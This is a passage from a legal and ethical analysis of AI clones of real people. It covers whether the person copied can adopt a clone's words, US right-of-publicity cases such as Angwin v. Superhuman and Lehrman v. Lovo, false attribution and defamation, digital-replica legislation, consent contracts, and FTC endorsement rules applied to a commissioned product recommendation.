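A person can adopt a text without feeling that they wrote it. A minister can defend a speech in parliament while thinking of the prose as the speechwriter's. One participant said that using AI was fine as long as the user reviewed the text before sending it, which is close to the adoption condition. But the postcards described a holiday that none of the participants had taken. The participants could approve the description of New York, but this gave them no first-hand knowledge of the trip.

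### Why a live clone is different

The management coach whose clone said "I would tell your boss today" could not approve that sentence as their own before the user saw it, and reviewing every reply would defeat the purpose of having a clone.

A defender of clones could say that the coach approved the system as a whole. The coach supplied the material, tried the clone, set its limits and agreed to let it speak. People do answer for words they have not seen, as a politician does for a press office's routine statements. In academic publishing, according to a comment on Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010), people credited with ghostwritten work generally have assistants vet it. A speechwriter who has worked with someone for years may rarely need correcting.

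This defence is right about responsibility, because the coach can promise in advance to correct the clone's mistakes, apologise for them and pay for the damage. But adopting words also means agreeing with them, and nobody can judge whether a sentence is good advice before knowing what it is. An assistant who vets an article for its author at least reads it and uses some judgement, whereas no human checks the clone's advice before the listener hears it.

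Treating the coach's general approval of the clone as advance agreement with everything it says would also imply that the coach holds contradictory views. A clone that talks to thousands of people will eventually tell one of them to report an impossible deadline and another, in much the same position, to wait.

A very accurate clone would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the clone gives 10,000 answers a month and the coach would agree with 95 per cent of them. The coach would disagree with the other 500, and listeners would have no way to tell which those were. Peng and colleagues found a weak match between people and their digital twins, which is a reason to doubt that clones reach 95 per cent on new questions. The coach could honestly say, "I expect to agree with most of what it tells you", but that is a prediction and may be wrong.

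The deployer could instead limit the clone to sentences the coach has already approved. That answers the objection that nobody can adopt words they haven't seen, but the software still chooses which sentence to give to whom. "Tell your boss today" may be sound advice in the coach's book and terrible advice for someone whose boss punishes complaints. The coach adopted it as a general rule, without knowing about this boss. Much of a clone's advantage over the book comes from tailoring advice to each person, and the coach has not approved that tailoring.

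The coach could also read transcripts and endorse answers later, as Scott did after her son argued with her Portrait. This is similar to ratification in law. But the listener may already have told the boss by the time the coach reads the transcript.

### Digital duplicates and personal scarcity

Philosophers usually call clones "digital duplicates", as Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues do in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) returns to the question, which he and John Danaher raised earlier, of whether duplicates might affect a person's value as a unique individual by making that person less scarce.

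Ghostwriting lets people communicate a little more than they could alone. A president with speechwriters can give more speeches but still has to deliver each one, and an executive who takes approval seriously has to read every letter. An AI clone can talk to thousands of people at once because nobody has to read what it says first, but for the same reason, the person it speaks for can't adopt its words as their own.

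Danaher and Nyholm also propose conditions under which using a duplicate is permissible. The person copied must give informed consent and be able to withdraw it, and should have a chance to try the duplicate and veto it before others use it. The duplicate must do at least some good, people must know they are talking to a duplicate, and someone must take suitable steps to reduce the risks. Finally, the situation must not call for the real person. Sending a duplicate to chat with one's spouse every evening would fail this last condition, because the spouse wants to be heard by the person they married. Danaher and Nyholm consider these conditions sufficient, but allow that a duplicate might be permissible in some cases without meeting all of them.

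None of the conditions requires the person being copied to approve each statement, so a coach's clone could be permissible even though its advice is not the coach's own. That position is reasonable, provided that listeners know the advice is not the coach's. If they are told only that they are talking to an AI, they could still assume that the coach endorses every answer.

Ghostwriting offers a model for a fuller notice. Gallicano and colleagues reproduce a notice that the communications consultant Shel Holtz drafted for an executive's blog. The executive explains that he talks through his thoughts several times a week with Mary Jones, who runs the company's communications and posts them for him, and he assures readers that "the messages you read are mine". A coach could explain just as openly how the clone works, but could not honestly give the same assurance about its live answers.

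## The named person's consent and the right of publicity

A company that puts a person's name on a chatbot without asking lacks the consent a ghostwriter has from the person who signs the work. In the United States, that person's main remedy is the right of publicity, a legal right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. It comes from state law and varies by state. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes an essay in which the journalist Julia Angwin counts at least 25 states with publicity statutes.

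### What the named person has to prove

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which is more than a century old, makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue to stop the use and recover damages.

California protects the right of publicity through a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, and through a common-law right developed by judges. The common-law right is broader because it protects a person's identity as a whole. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue under it over a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig turning letters on a set like hers, although the advertisement neither named nor pictured her.

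| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company used | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity |
| What for | Advertising or trade, within New York | On or in products, or for advertising or selling | The company's own advantage |
| Missing consent | Written | Prior | Any |
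| Did the company have to know? | Only for exemplary damages, which punish | Yes | No |

Under all three, a company that sells a chatbot under a management coach's name without asking faces liability even if the replies sound nothing like the coach. The company would face much less legal risk, at least in New York, if it used an invented name for a text-only chatbot that copied the coach's prose perfectly. Judge Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, notes that New York courts have consistently dismissed claims over fictitious characters who merely share some of a real person's traits.

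### The sound-alike singers

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) held that Midler had no claim under section 3344 because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But it allowed a common-law claim against sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

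Tom Waits relied on the same rule when he sued the snack company Frito-Lay. Waits refused on principle to do commercials, and Frito-Lay had used an imitator with a similar gravelly voice in a radio advertisement for Doritos. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Frito-Lay objected that nobody can own a musical style, but the court answered that the jury's verdict concerned Waits's voice, not his style.

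These cases fit synthetic speech well, because a company that clones a famous broadcaster's voice for a product is doing with software what Ford did with Hedwig. They help less when a chatbot imitates someone's prose, which is closer to style than a voice is. They also protect only voices the public knows, so a teacher or an accountant would need a different basis for a claim.

### Angwin v. Superhuman

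Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman, launched Expert Review in August 2025. For $12 a month, customers could get comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. The feature had no voice or face and depended entirely on those names.

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Berman, 2026), the complaint filed for Julia Angwin, describes what a customer saw. The software first showed the messages "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". It then displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and described her as an investigative journalist and Pulitzer Prize finalist. Short comments, such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake", appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample wording into the draft.

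The phrase "Applying ideas from" could introduce a summary of Angwin's books, but a customer who reads "finding experts to review your piece" may well expect an expert to be involved. The complaint alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers think that the experts were giving the feedback, or at least had some connection with it. No court has decided whether that is true.

Angwin learned about the tool from a 9 March 2026 article by Casey Newton, a journalist who had found that the tool used his name. She sued two days later. The other names included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool also used the names of obscure academics and of people who had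 died.

Angwin objected to the advice as well as to the unpaid use of her name. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes her as saying the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex". According to the complaint, a student who followed the advice and got a bad grade might blame her.

Superhuman replied that the tool drew on public information and published work, Times Higher Education reports. The company apologised and withdrew the feature but maintained that the claims had no merit. It says it withdrew the feature before Angwin sued, but The A.V. Club's headline, *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*, puts the withdrawal after the suit. The timing makes little difference to damages, which would cover past use, but it could affect whether a judge sees any need to order the company to stop.

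The defence that the works were public would help more against a copyright claim, which Angwin did not bring. Schneider, in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that copyright concerns the copying of creative work, while the right of publicity concerns the commercial use of someone's identity. Anyone may read Angwin's books and teach what they learned, but that freedom doesn't include selling a service under her name.

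Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, blurred this distinction in an interview with Nilay Patel, a journalist whose name was also in the tool (The Verge, *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, 2026). Patel asked three times how much the company should pay to use his name. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* quotes Mehrotra's reply that people whose work is used should get attribution. But attribution means crediting people with something they said. According to the complaint, Grammarly inferred from Angwin's published work what advice she would give, and she may disagree with that advice.

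The complaint makes one claim under each of the three laws in the table and a fourth for unjust enrichment, alleging that Superhuman kept money it should in fairness give up. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, with a subclass of New York residents. Her lawyers estimate that the class has at least hundreds of members and that more than $5 million is at stake. They ask for damages, an injunction and the company's profits from the feature.

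Three of the four claims face obstacles unrelated to AI. Two rely on California law, but Angwin lives in New York. Her lawyers argue that California law should still protect her because Superhuman built the tool at its California headquarters and distributed it from there. The unjust enrichment claim may also fail if New York law governs it, because Oetken held in the Lovo case that the Civil Rights Law displaces such claims. Angwin's judge, John Koeltl, sits in the same court as Oetken but doesn't have to follow his ruling.

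Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed nothing after the March complaint as of 8 June 2026, and no ruling or settlement has been reported since. The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians are making similar arguments in a proposed class action in Massachusetts, which accuses the AI music company Suno of exploiting their identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

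### A cloned voice under another name

The Lovo case has gone further. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, each sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman's anonymous customer paid him $1,200 and promised to use the recordings only for internal, academic research. Sage's customer paid her $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, and said the recordings would stay inside the company. According to the actors, both customers worked for Lovo, a company whose software reads text aloud in synthetic voices.

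The actors later heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast he had never recorded. Lovo was offering subscribers clones of both voices, his as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had permission and had removed the voices. The actors allege that the voices stayed available.

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. In July 2025 Judge Oetken let some of the claims continue.

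| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York sections 50 and 51 | Continues | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York consumer protection | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright, Sage's original recording | Continues | The claim concerns the recording itself |
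| Copyright, training the AI | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint gave too little detail |
| Copyright, the clones' speech | Dismissed | A new recording may imitate an old one |
| Federal trademark law, including false endorsement | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service and did not use them as a brand |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
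| Unjust enrichment and similar claims | Dismissed | The New York statute displaces them |

Lovo's main argument under section 50 was that the older sections must not cover digital replicas of living people, because the legislature had to pass an amendment in 2021 to cover replicas of dead performers. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the legislature had no need to mention living people because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as someone's portrait. He also rejected the idea that an invented name like Kyle Snow protects a company that has copied a real person's voice.

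Two other parts of the decision matter for conversational clones. New York gives people only a year to sue, starting when the offending material first appears. That would usually bar a complaint about an old photograph that is still online. But Lovo's software kept producing new speech, and Oetken thought this might restart that period. The same argument would presumably apply to a chatbot that composes a new reply each time. He also warned that Lovo's subscribers could be liable for using the voices, so a deployer that buys a clone can't assume the seller bears all the risk.

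The actors may never collect anything, because Lovo filed for bankruptcy. The judge stayed the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Face swapping and the transformative-use defence

Kyland Young, who appeared on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets people put their own faces on celebrities in film and television clips. Clips from the free version carry a watermark with the app's name, and users have to pay to remove it. Young argued that the watermarked clips of him were therefore advertisements for the paid version.

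Three Ninth Circuit judges refused to throw out *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024). They rejected the company's argument that federal copyright law overrides Young's claim, because he objected to the use of his likeness in advertising, not to the copying of a television programme. They also found it plausible that the company knew it was using his likeness, since he alleged that people could search its clips for particular individuals.

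That reasoning would help the people named in Expert Review, which displayed a short biography with each name. It would help less against a general chatbot that imitates anyone a user names, because its developer may never learn which names users chose.

The company also relied on transformative use, a defence that California courts developed to protect free expression. The test is whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for an original work or is "the very sum and substance" of it. The judges thought a jury could reject the defence because Young appeared in the clips in the roles he was known for. The defence would have the same weakness for an unauthorised clone of a coach that gives coaching advice. It would be much stronger for a novelist who made the coach a character in a story about bankruptcy.

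The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the judges declined to consider a separate free-speech defence under the First Amendment. It may still be more useful to plaintiffs than these limits suggest. The company had appealed mid-case, after losing a motion under California's law against lawsuits meant to silence speech. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger panel of the court ended such immediate appeals in October 2025, so companies in the same position can no longer use them to delay a case.

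### What the right leaves out

The right of publicity covers commercial use, and many imitations have no commercial purpose. Someone who builds a chatbot of an ex-partner from old messages and uses it at home isn't advertising or selling anything. The ex-partner may find this much worse than appearing in an advertisement, but sections 50 and 51 would not help. A classroom bot that answers as a living politician probably also falls outside them. The position is less clear when users make free bots on a platform that earns money from advertising, such as Meta's, because the platform profits from the visits even if the bot's creator doesn't.

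Platforms may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that this exception covers only federal intellectual property, which excludes the right of publicity because it comes from state law. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that the exception can include state publicity claims. Neither case was about a chatbot, and a platform whose own model writes the replies will find it harder to argue that the words are a user's.

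Free speech also limits the right. Oetken notes that New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Biographers may write about a living person without permission, and satirists may attribute absurd invented statements to a president. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over the television drama *Feud*, which showed her giving an interview that never took place. The court reasoned that viewers of such dramas expect invented dialogue.

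A chatbot can claim some of the same protection, but only if it does something similar. A Taylor Swift bot that makes fun of her lyrics is parody. The Meta bots that flirted with users and claimed to be the real Swift were not commenting on her, and a parody label doesn't change that. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that it did.

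The dead have much weaker protection. New York's 2021 law covers people who lived in the state when they died, and its protection lasts 40 years after death, compared with 70 in California. Both states generally require that the person's identity had commercial value at death or because of it. A family like that of Sewell Setzer, the teenager imitated on Character.AI, would struggle to meet that condition. Celebrities' estates do better. The comedian George Carlin's estate sued in January 2024 over an hour-long special that imitated his voice, and within three months the makers agreed to take it down permanently.

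Living people who aren't famous have rights, but those rights may not be worth much. Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities, and their claim under New York law still went forward. In California, section 3344 sets minimum damages of $750, which few lawyers would pursue for a single client. Lawyers usually bring class actions instead, though these can produce very small payments. When Facebook used ordinary members' names to advertise products to their friends, the members argued that their names had value to people who knew them. The case settled for $20 million, and those who filed claims got about $15 each.

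Angwin's case could show whether this works for AI imitations, since her proposed class would include both King and the obscure academics. A court may have to decide what each name was worth to Grammarly. The company could argue that a name few customers recognised brought in no subscriptions, and the academics could answer that it still chose to put their names on its product.

### Words the person never said

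Paying a person for the use of their name does not repair the damage to their reputation if people think they gave terrible advice. Defamation law covers that kind of harm. A person suing for defamation generally has to show that someone communicated a false statement of fact about them to others, that the statement harmed their reputation, and that the speaker was at fault. When an AI assistant imitates someone, the false statement may simply be that the person said these words.

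The US Supreme Court considered invented quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that the journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted him as saying things he never said, including that colleagues considered him an "intellectual gigolo". The Court said that a made-up quotation can harm people by attributing a false claim to them, or by making them look bad for supposedly saying it. But an altered quotation counts as false only if the change materially affects its meaning. Masson eventually lost before a jury.

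The coach would have a reasonable claim if a bot said, in the coach's name, that the coach lied to clients. Advice such as "Tell your boss today" is much harder to sue over, because it may be bad without making the coach look dishonest or incompetent. Fault is also hard to prove when nobody chose the sentence. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a deployer can say it never saw the reply. That excuse is weaker if the coach has complained and the deployer has left the bot running.

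Some states also recognise a claim called false light, for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. California allows this claim, but New York does not. De Havilland brought it too, because *Feud* had her calling her sister a "bitch". She lost partly because the court did not consider the portrayal highly offensive. Angwin's complaint includes neither defamation nor false light, although it objects to advice attributed to her that she never gave.

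English law addresses false attribution more directly. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people can sue over a literary work falsely attributed to them without proving that it harmed their reputation. The politician and diarist Alan Clark used this rule against the London *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries under his name and photograph. Each column named the journalist who wrote it, but in 1998 the judge found that many readers would still take Clark for the author. A page of AI-written advice with someone's name at the top might well fall under this rule, but a three-word comment like "Sharpen the opening" is probably too short to be a literary work.

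### Newer laws on digital replicas

Legislators have responded to AI mainly by protecting voices and faces. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, expressly including simulated voices, to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. This covers a website that sells unauthorised clones of singers, but probably not a general model that can imitate a singer among many other things.

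The NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced in both houses of the US Congress in April 2025, is a bill that would give people a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs could extend it to a maximum of 70 years by continuing to use it. The bill has exceptions for news, biography, criticism and parody.

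Denmark's government went further in 2025 by proposing to extend the protection to everyone, famous or not, through copyright law. The proposal would forbid publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. It was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. Satire and parody would remain legal. Because the ban would also cover non-commercial use, it could help a private person whose former classmates publish a talking clone of them as a joke.

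The bill and the Danish proposal both leave a large gap for conversational imitation, because neither covers the use of a name and text without a voice or face. Neither would have covered Expert Review, which used only a name and some text, and neither would cover a chatbot that answers as Kim Scott only in writing. Both could cover an unauthorised copy of her Portrait, which has a voice and an animated face, if the likeness were realistic enough. Anyone whose name appears on written advice still has to rely mostly on older laws like New York's, which covers names and was passed before commercial radio existed.

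### What consent should specify

Consent defeats a publicity claim, so a company that wants to offer an authorised clone needs to know what it has permission to do. In Lovo, an informal agreement led to a dispute over exactly that. The company relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which allowed customers to use a voice-over for almost anything except commercials, while the actors relied on messages promising a much narrower use. The actors had to sue, and Judge Oetken found only that the messages plausibly took priority.

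The agreement should therefore list the topics the clone may discuss and specify what it must do when a listener asks about something else. The management coach might allow advice on meetings and deadlines but not on medical leave or whether to sue an employer. The agreement should also cover uses that listeners don't see, such as training other products, because Lehrman and Sage accused Lovo of using their recordings for that too. Under a California law in effect since January 2025, a contract that lets a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work can be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union.

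Permission should also expire. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would limit a living adult's licence to ten years, but a shorter term makes sense for someone who gives advice, because advisers change their minds. The contract should specify whether the clone may continue after the person's death and whether the company may sell the rights. Oetken describes a dispute in which a court ordered an influencer to hand over her social media accounts to a company that held trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court later set aside part of the order. Someone who bought the rights to a clone would also get a system that continues to speak in the person's voice.

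Nobody can approve every live reply in advance, so a clause that gives the named person "approval" means little unless it specifies what that person approves. The coach could approve the source material, the instructions to the model and a set of test answers before launch, then read a sample of conversations each month. The contract should give the coach access to those conversations, with listeners' identities removed, and set a deadline for correcting a bad answer. It should also forbid the deployer from telling listeners that the coach has approved answers the coach has never seen.

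The contract's terms on withdrawing consent need the most technical detail. If a clone works by retrieving passages from an archive, the company can delete the archive and the clone's instructions. If the company has fine-tuned a model on the person's writing, it has to stop using that model or train a replacement without the material. The contract should require written proof of whichever step applies by a set date, so that a named person who withdraws consent doesn't end up arguing, as Lehrman and Sage did, about whether the clone is still for sale.

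## Endorsement rules applied to an imitated adviser

The right of publicity belongs to the named person, so a listener who buys a useless product on a clone's recommendation can't sue under it. The named person can't either after agreeing to that use. Endorsement law is meant to protect the listener, and it depends on whose opinion the audience thinks it is getting and whether that person holds it.

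The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains its approach to endorsements in *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. The Guides are advisory; the binding law is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC warns businesses that ignoring the Guides may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, but in court it would have to prove that the advertising itself was deceptive.

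Suppose a dermatologist licenses an AI clone of herself to a skin-care app, which labels it "AI version". A user describes an itchy rash, and the clone replies in a synthetic version of her voice, "In my opinion, this is the best cream for eczema." The app doesn't mention that the cream's maker pays it a commission on each sale.

### Whether the recommendation is an endorsement

The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. Using a person's name, likeness or "other identifying personal characteristics" can be enough to make a message an endorsement.

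In one of the Guides' examples, an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson speaks for the company and is not an endorser. In another, a famous racing driver in a tyre commercial is an endorser, because viewers will assume that the driver believes in the tyres. An anonymous chatbot in the skin-care app would be like the announcer, but the dermatologist's clone is more like the driver, since people consult it to find out what she thinks.

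The app isn't exempt from the Guides just because software composed the sentence. Under the 2023 revision, an endorser may merely "appear to be" an individual. When the FTC adopted this wording, it explained that the wording covers virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and organisations that don't exist. The "AI version" label might convince some users that the opinion isn't the dermatologist's, but selling access to her clone encourages them to think it is.

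### Whether the dermatologist holds that opinion

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. Someone presented as an expert must also have the relevant qualifications and have used that expertise to evaluate the product. The evaluation must be at least as thorough as experts in the field would normally require to support the same conclusion. If the endorsement implies a comparison with other products, the expert must have made that comparison.

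The clone's sentence could meet these requirements if the dermatologist had studied good clinical trials of the cream, compared it with the leading alternatives and told the app that she thought it was the best. The clone could reword her view but not distort it. If she had recommended the cream only for adults with mild eczema, the clone couldn't recommend it for a baby.

An advertiser must use an endorser's exact words if the ad presents the wording as exact, for example by putting it in quotation marks. The Guides don't address whether a first-person sentence spoken in a copy of the endorser's voice also presents the wording as exact. A cautious app developer would ask the dermatologist to approve the wording.

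Even if she is sincere, the maker needs evidence that the cream treats eczema, because an endorsement can't include a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly.

#### She has never tried the cream

Under the Guides, a dermatologist who endorses a cream needs to have used it herself only if the advertisement represents that she uses it. Studying sound trials may be enough evaluation to support a claim about how well the cream works, but not the claim "I use it every winter".

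If she has never evaluated the cream, the recommendation fails the test for experts, even if the cream is excellent. Under the Guides, the expert must have reached the conclusion that a comparative endorsement conveys. An evaluation by her clone fits this rule poorly, even if the clone read the trials and applied the criteria in her textbook. The clone has at most predicted her conclusion, and the digital-twin experiments by Peng and colleagues give little reason to trust such predictions on new questions.

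In another of the FTC's examples, a doctor says in an advertisement that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points, after seeing only letters from satisfied customers or a study of rodents. The endorsement is likely to be deceptive because other doctors would not consider that evidence adequate. A clone that repeats claims from the maker's sales material in a doctor's voice would have the same problem.

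#### She has changed her mind

Suppose instead that the dermatologist evaluated the cream in 2024 and recommended it, but a later study persuaded her that it irritates many patients' skin. An advertiser may keep using an expert's or celebrity's endorsement only while it has "good reason to believe" that the person still holds the view. It can meet this duty by asking the endorser at reasonable intervals. What counts as reasonable depends on changes in the product and its competitors, new evidence about how well the product works, and the terms of the advertiser's contracts.

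The FTC gives the example of a building contractor who praised a paint on social media before the manufacturer changed the formula. The old post can stay up if its date is clear. But if the manufacturer shares the post again, it has to check that the contractor holds the same view of the new paint, because readers will assume the contractor does.

A clone's recommendation has no such date. Each user hears it as the dermatologist's present opinion, so each reply is closer to sharing the post again than to leaving it online. If she has told the app's operator that she changed her mind, the operator has no good reason to let the clone keep recommending the cream. If she has told nobody, responsibility depends on whether the operator and the cream's maker checked recently enough. The operator would also have to remove the 2024 recommendation from the archive the clone searches, or the clone might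 keep finding it.

### Disclosure of the commission

The Guides also require disclosure of a "material connection", meaning a link between the endorser and the seller that the audience wouldn't reasonably expect and that might affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Disclosure is necessary if even a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about the link or expect it.

People's expectations about payment depend on the setting. Television viewers would expect a physician in an advertisement for an anti-snoring product to receive a reasonable fee, but not a percentage of sales. On social media, people might not expect the physician to be paid at all, and might take the recommendation for independent professional advice. A private conversation about a rash is even more like a consultation, so many users probably wouldn't suspect a commission.

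The skin-care app complicates this because the maker pays the app, not the dermatologist. She has an indirect financial link to the maker if she receives a share of the app's revenue, but she may have none if she receives a fixed fee or nothing. Even so, the app chooses which products the clone may recommend, and users would want to know that the app profits from that choice.

The FTC's example of a website that ranks headphones is a better guide. If manufacturers pay for higher rankings, the rankings are deceptive even if the site discloses the payments. If the site ranks the headphones independently and then earns a commission when readers buy them, a clear disclosure is enough. By the same reasoning, the app could disclose its commission on a cream that the dermatologist had chosen, but a disclosure wouldn't excuse presenting the cream with the highest commission as her favourite.

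The label "AI version" doesn't disclose any payment. A user who reads it may even trust the recommendation more, because they assume software has no reason to favour one cream. An adequate notice could be as short as "The maker of this cream pays us when you buy it." The Guides don't require disclosure of every detail of the arrangement, but people need to understand its nature well enough to judge its significance.

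The notice must also be hard to miss and easy to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable, so a link labelled "more" or a line on the clone's profile page would not be enough. If the recommendation is spoken, the notice should be spoken too, and if the clone also has a face on the screen, the notice should be both spoken and shown on screen. It is best placed beside the recommendation. Nothing else in the conversation may contradict it, so the app must stop the clone from assuring users that nobody profits from its advice.

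### Who may be liable

Advertisers can be liable for deceptive endorsements even when the endorser isn't. The FTC rejected a comment that called it unreasonable to expect advertisers to monitor their endorsers. Endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive. The same standard applies to advertising agencies, review brokers and "other similar intermediaries" that help create or spread such claims.

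In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company pays a dermatologist to post on social media that its acne treatment is "clinically proven", and gives her a write-up of a badly flawed study. She is liable because someone with her training should have noticed the flaws, and the company is liable too. If the study she sees looks sound but the company has hidden a larger one that found no significant benefit, only the company is liable.

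That dermatologist wrote the post herself, while the licensed clone speaks without her knowledge. None of the FTC's examples covers this case, but the standard for what an endorser should know suggests the following results.

| Situation | Dermatologist | App and cream maker |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the recommendation after a proper evaluation, but the app hides the commission | Possibly liable if she knew about the commission | Probably liable |
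| She approved the recommendation without evaluating the cream | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| She never evaluated the cream, and her licence forbids product recommendations | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| She changed her mind and told them both | Probably not liable if she asked them to stop | Probably liable |
| She changed her mind and told nobody | Possibly liable | Liable if they should have checked |

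The hardest case for the dermatologist is a licence that allows product recommendations but doesn't let her review them. She could say she never heard the clone mention the cream. The FTC could answer that someone who lets an app sell products in her voice should expect it to do so. A contract that lists the approved products would protect her better than one that doesn't limit which products the app can recommend.

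The app could count as an intermediary for the cream, and it also advertises its own service. The FTC did not intend "intermediaries" to include firms that merely provide production services, with no part in developing the content and no direct knowledge of whether an endorsement is accurate. The company that developed the underlying model could argue that it is in a similar position if it only supplies a general model, but the app couldn't, because it put the cream in the clone's instructions.

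### The fake reviews rule

The Guides explain a general ban on deception, but the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, is itself binding. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation, according to Benesch's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (2026). If a court counted every conversation as a violation, the app's penalties for a hundred conversations could reach $5.3 million.

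The rule prohibits businesses from creating or selling testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists, whether that person used the product, or what their experience with it was. FTC staff write in guidance that using a celebrity's avatar without permission to praise a product would violate the rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had actually given the testimonial. They also advise businesses not to write a testimonial for someone unless they have a reasonable basis for thinking it truthfully describes that person's experience. An app with a clone effectively writes a new testimonial each time the clone recommends a product.

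But the rule is narrower than the Guides. It covers false claims about experience but not about opinion. If the dermatologist has never used the cream, "I use it on my own patients" could violate the rule, but "In my opinion, this is the best cream" might not, unless listeners took it to imply that she had tried it. The rule also doesn't require influencers to disclose payments from brands, so the FTC would have to challenge the hidden commission under section 5.

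The rule also does not let consumers sue under it. A user who bought the cream would have to complain to the FTC or find a claim under another law, such as a state consumer-protection statute.

### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

The dermatologist may have a federal claim of her own if the app exceeds what she agreed to. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, allows lawsuits over false or misleading representations likely to confuse people about who sponsored or approved a product. Tom Waits also won on this ground in his case over the Doritos advertisement, although the appeals court struck the separate $100,000 award because it duplicated his other damages.

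The voice actors who sued Lovo lost their claims under this law. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that using a voice clone can support a claim of false association only if someone uses the voice to endorse or promote something. The skin-care app uses the dermatologist's clone to promote the cream. If she licensed the clone only for general skin advice, its praise would falsely suggest that she approved of the cream.

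The dermatologist might still lose if few people know who she is. American Legal Blogger (2025) cites two cases, *Electra* and *Souza*, in which models sued after clubs put their pictures in advertisements. The federal appeals court for New York recognised that using someone's likeness to create an unauthorised endorsement can violate section 43(a), but the models lost these claims because they hadn't shown that they were well enough known. The dermatologist could argue that the app's users know her, since the app introduces her by name.

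The maker of a competing cream might also sue under the false advertising part of section 43(a). The user who bought the first cream can't, because in 2014 the US Supreme Court limited such lawsuits to people with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales. The Lanham Act therefore protects users only when someone else has a reason to sue.

### Advice that isn't advertising

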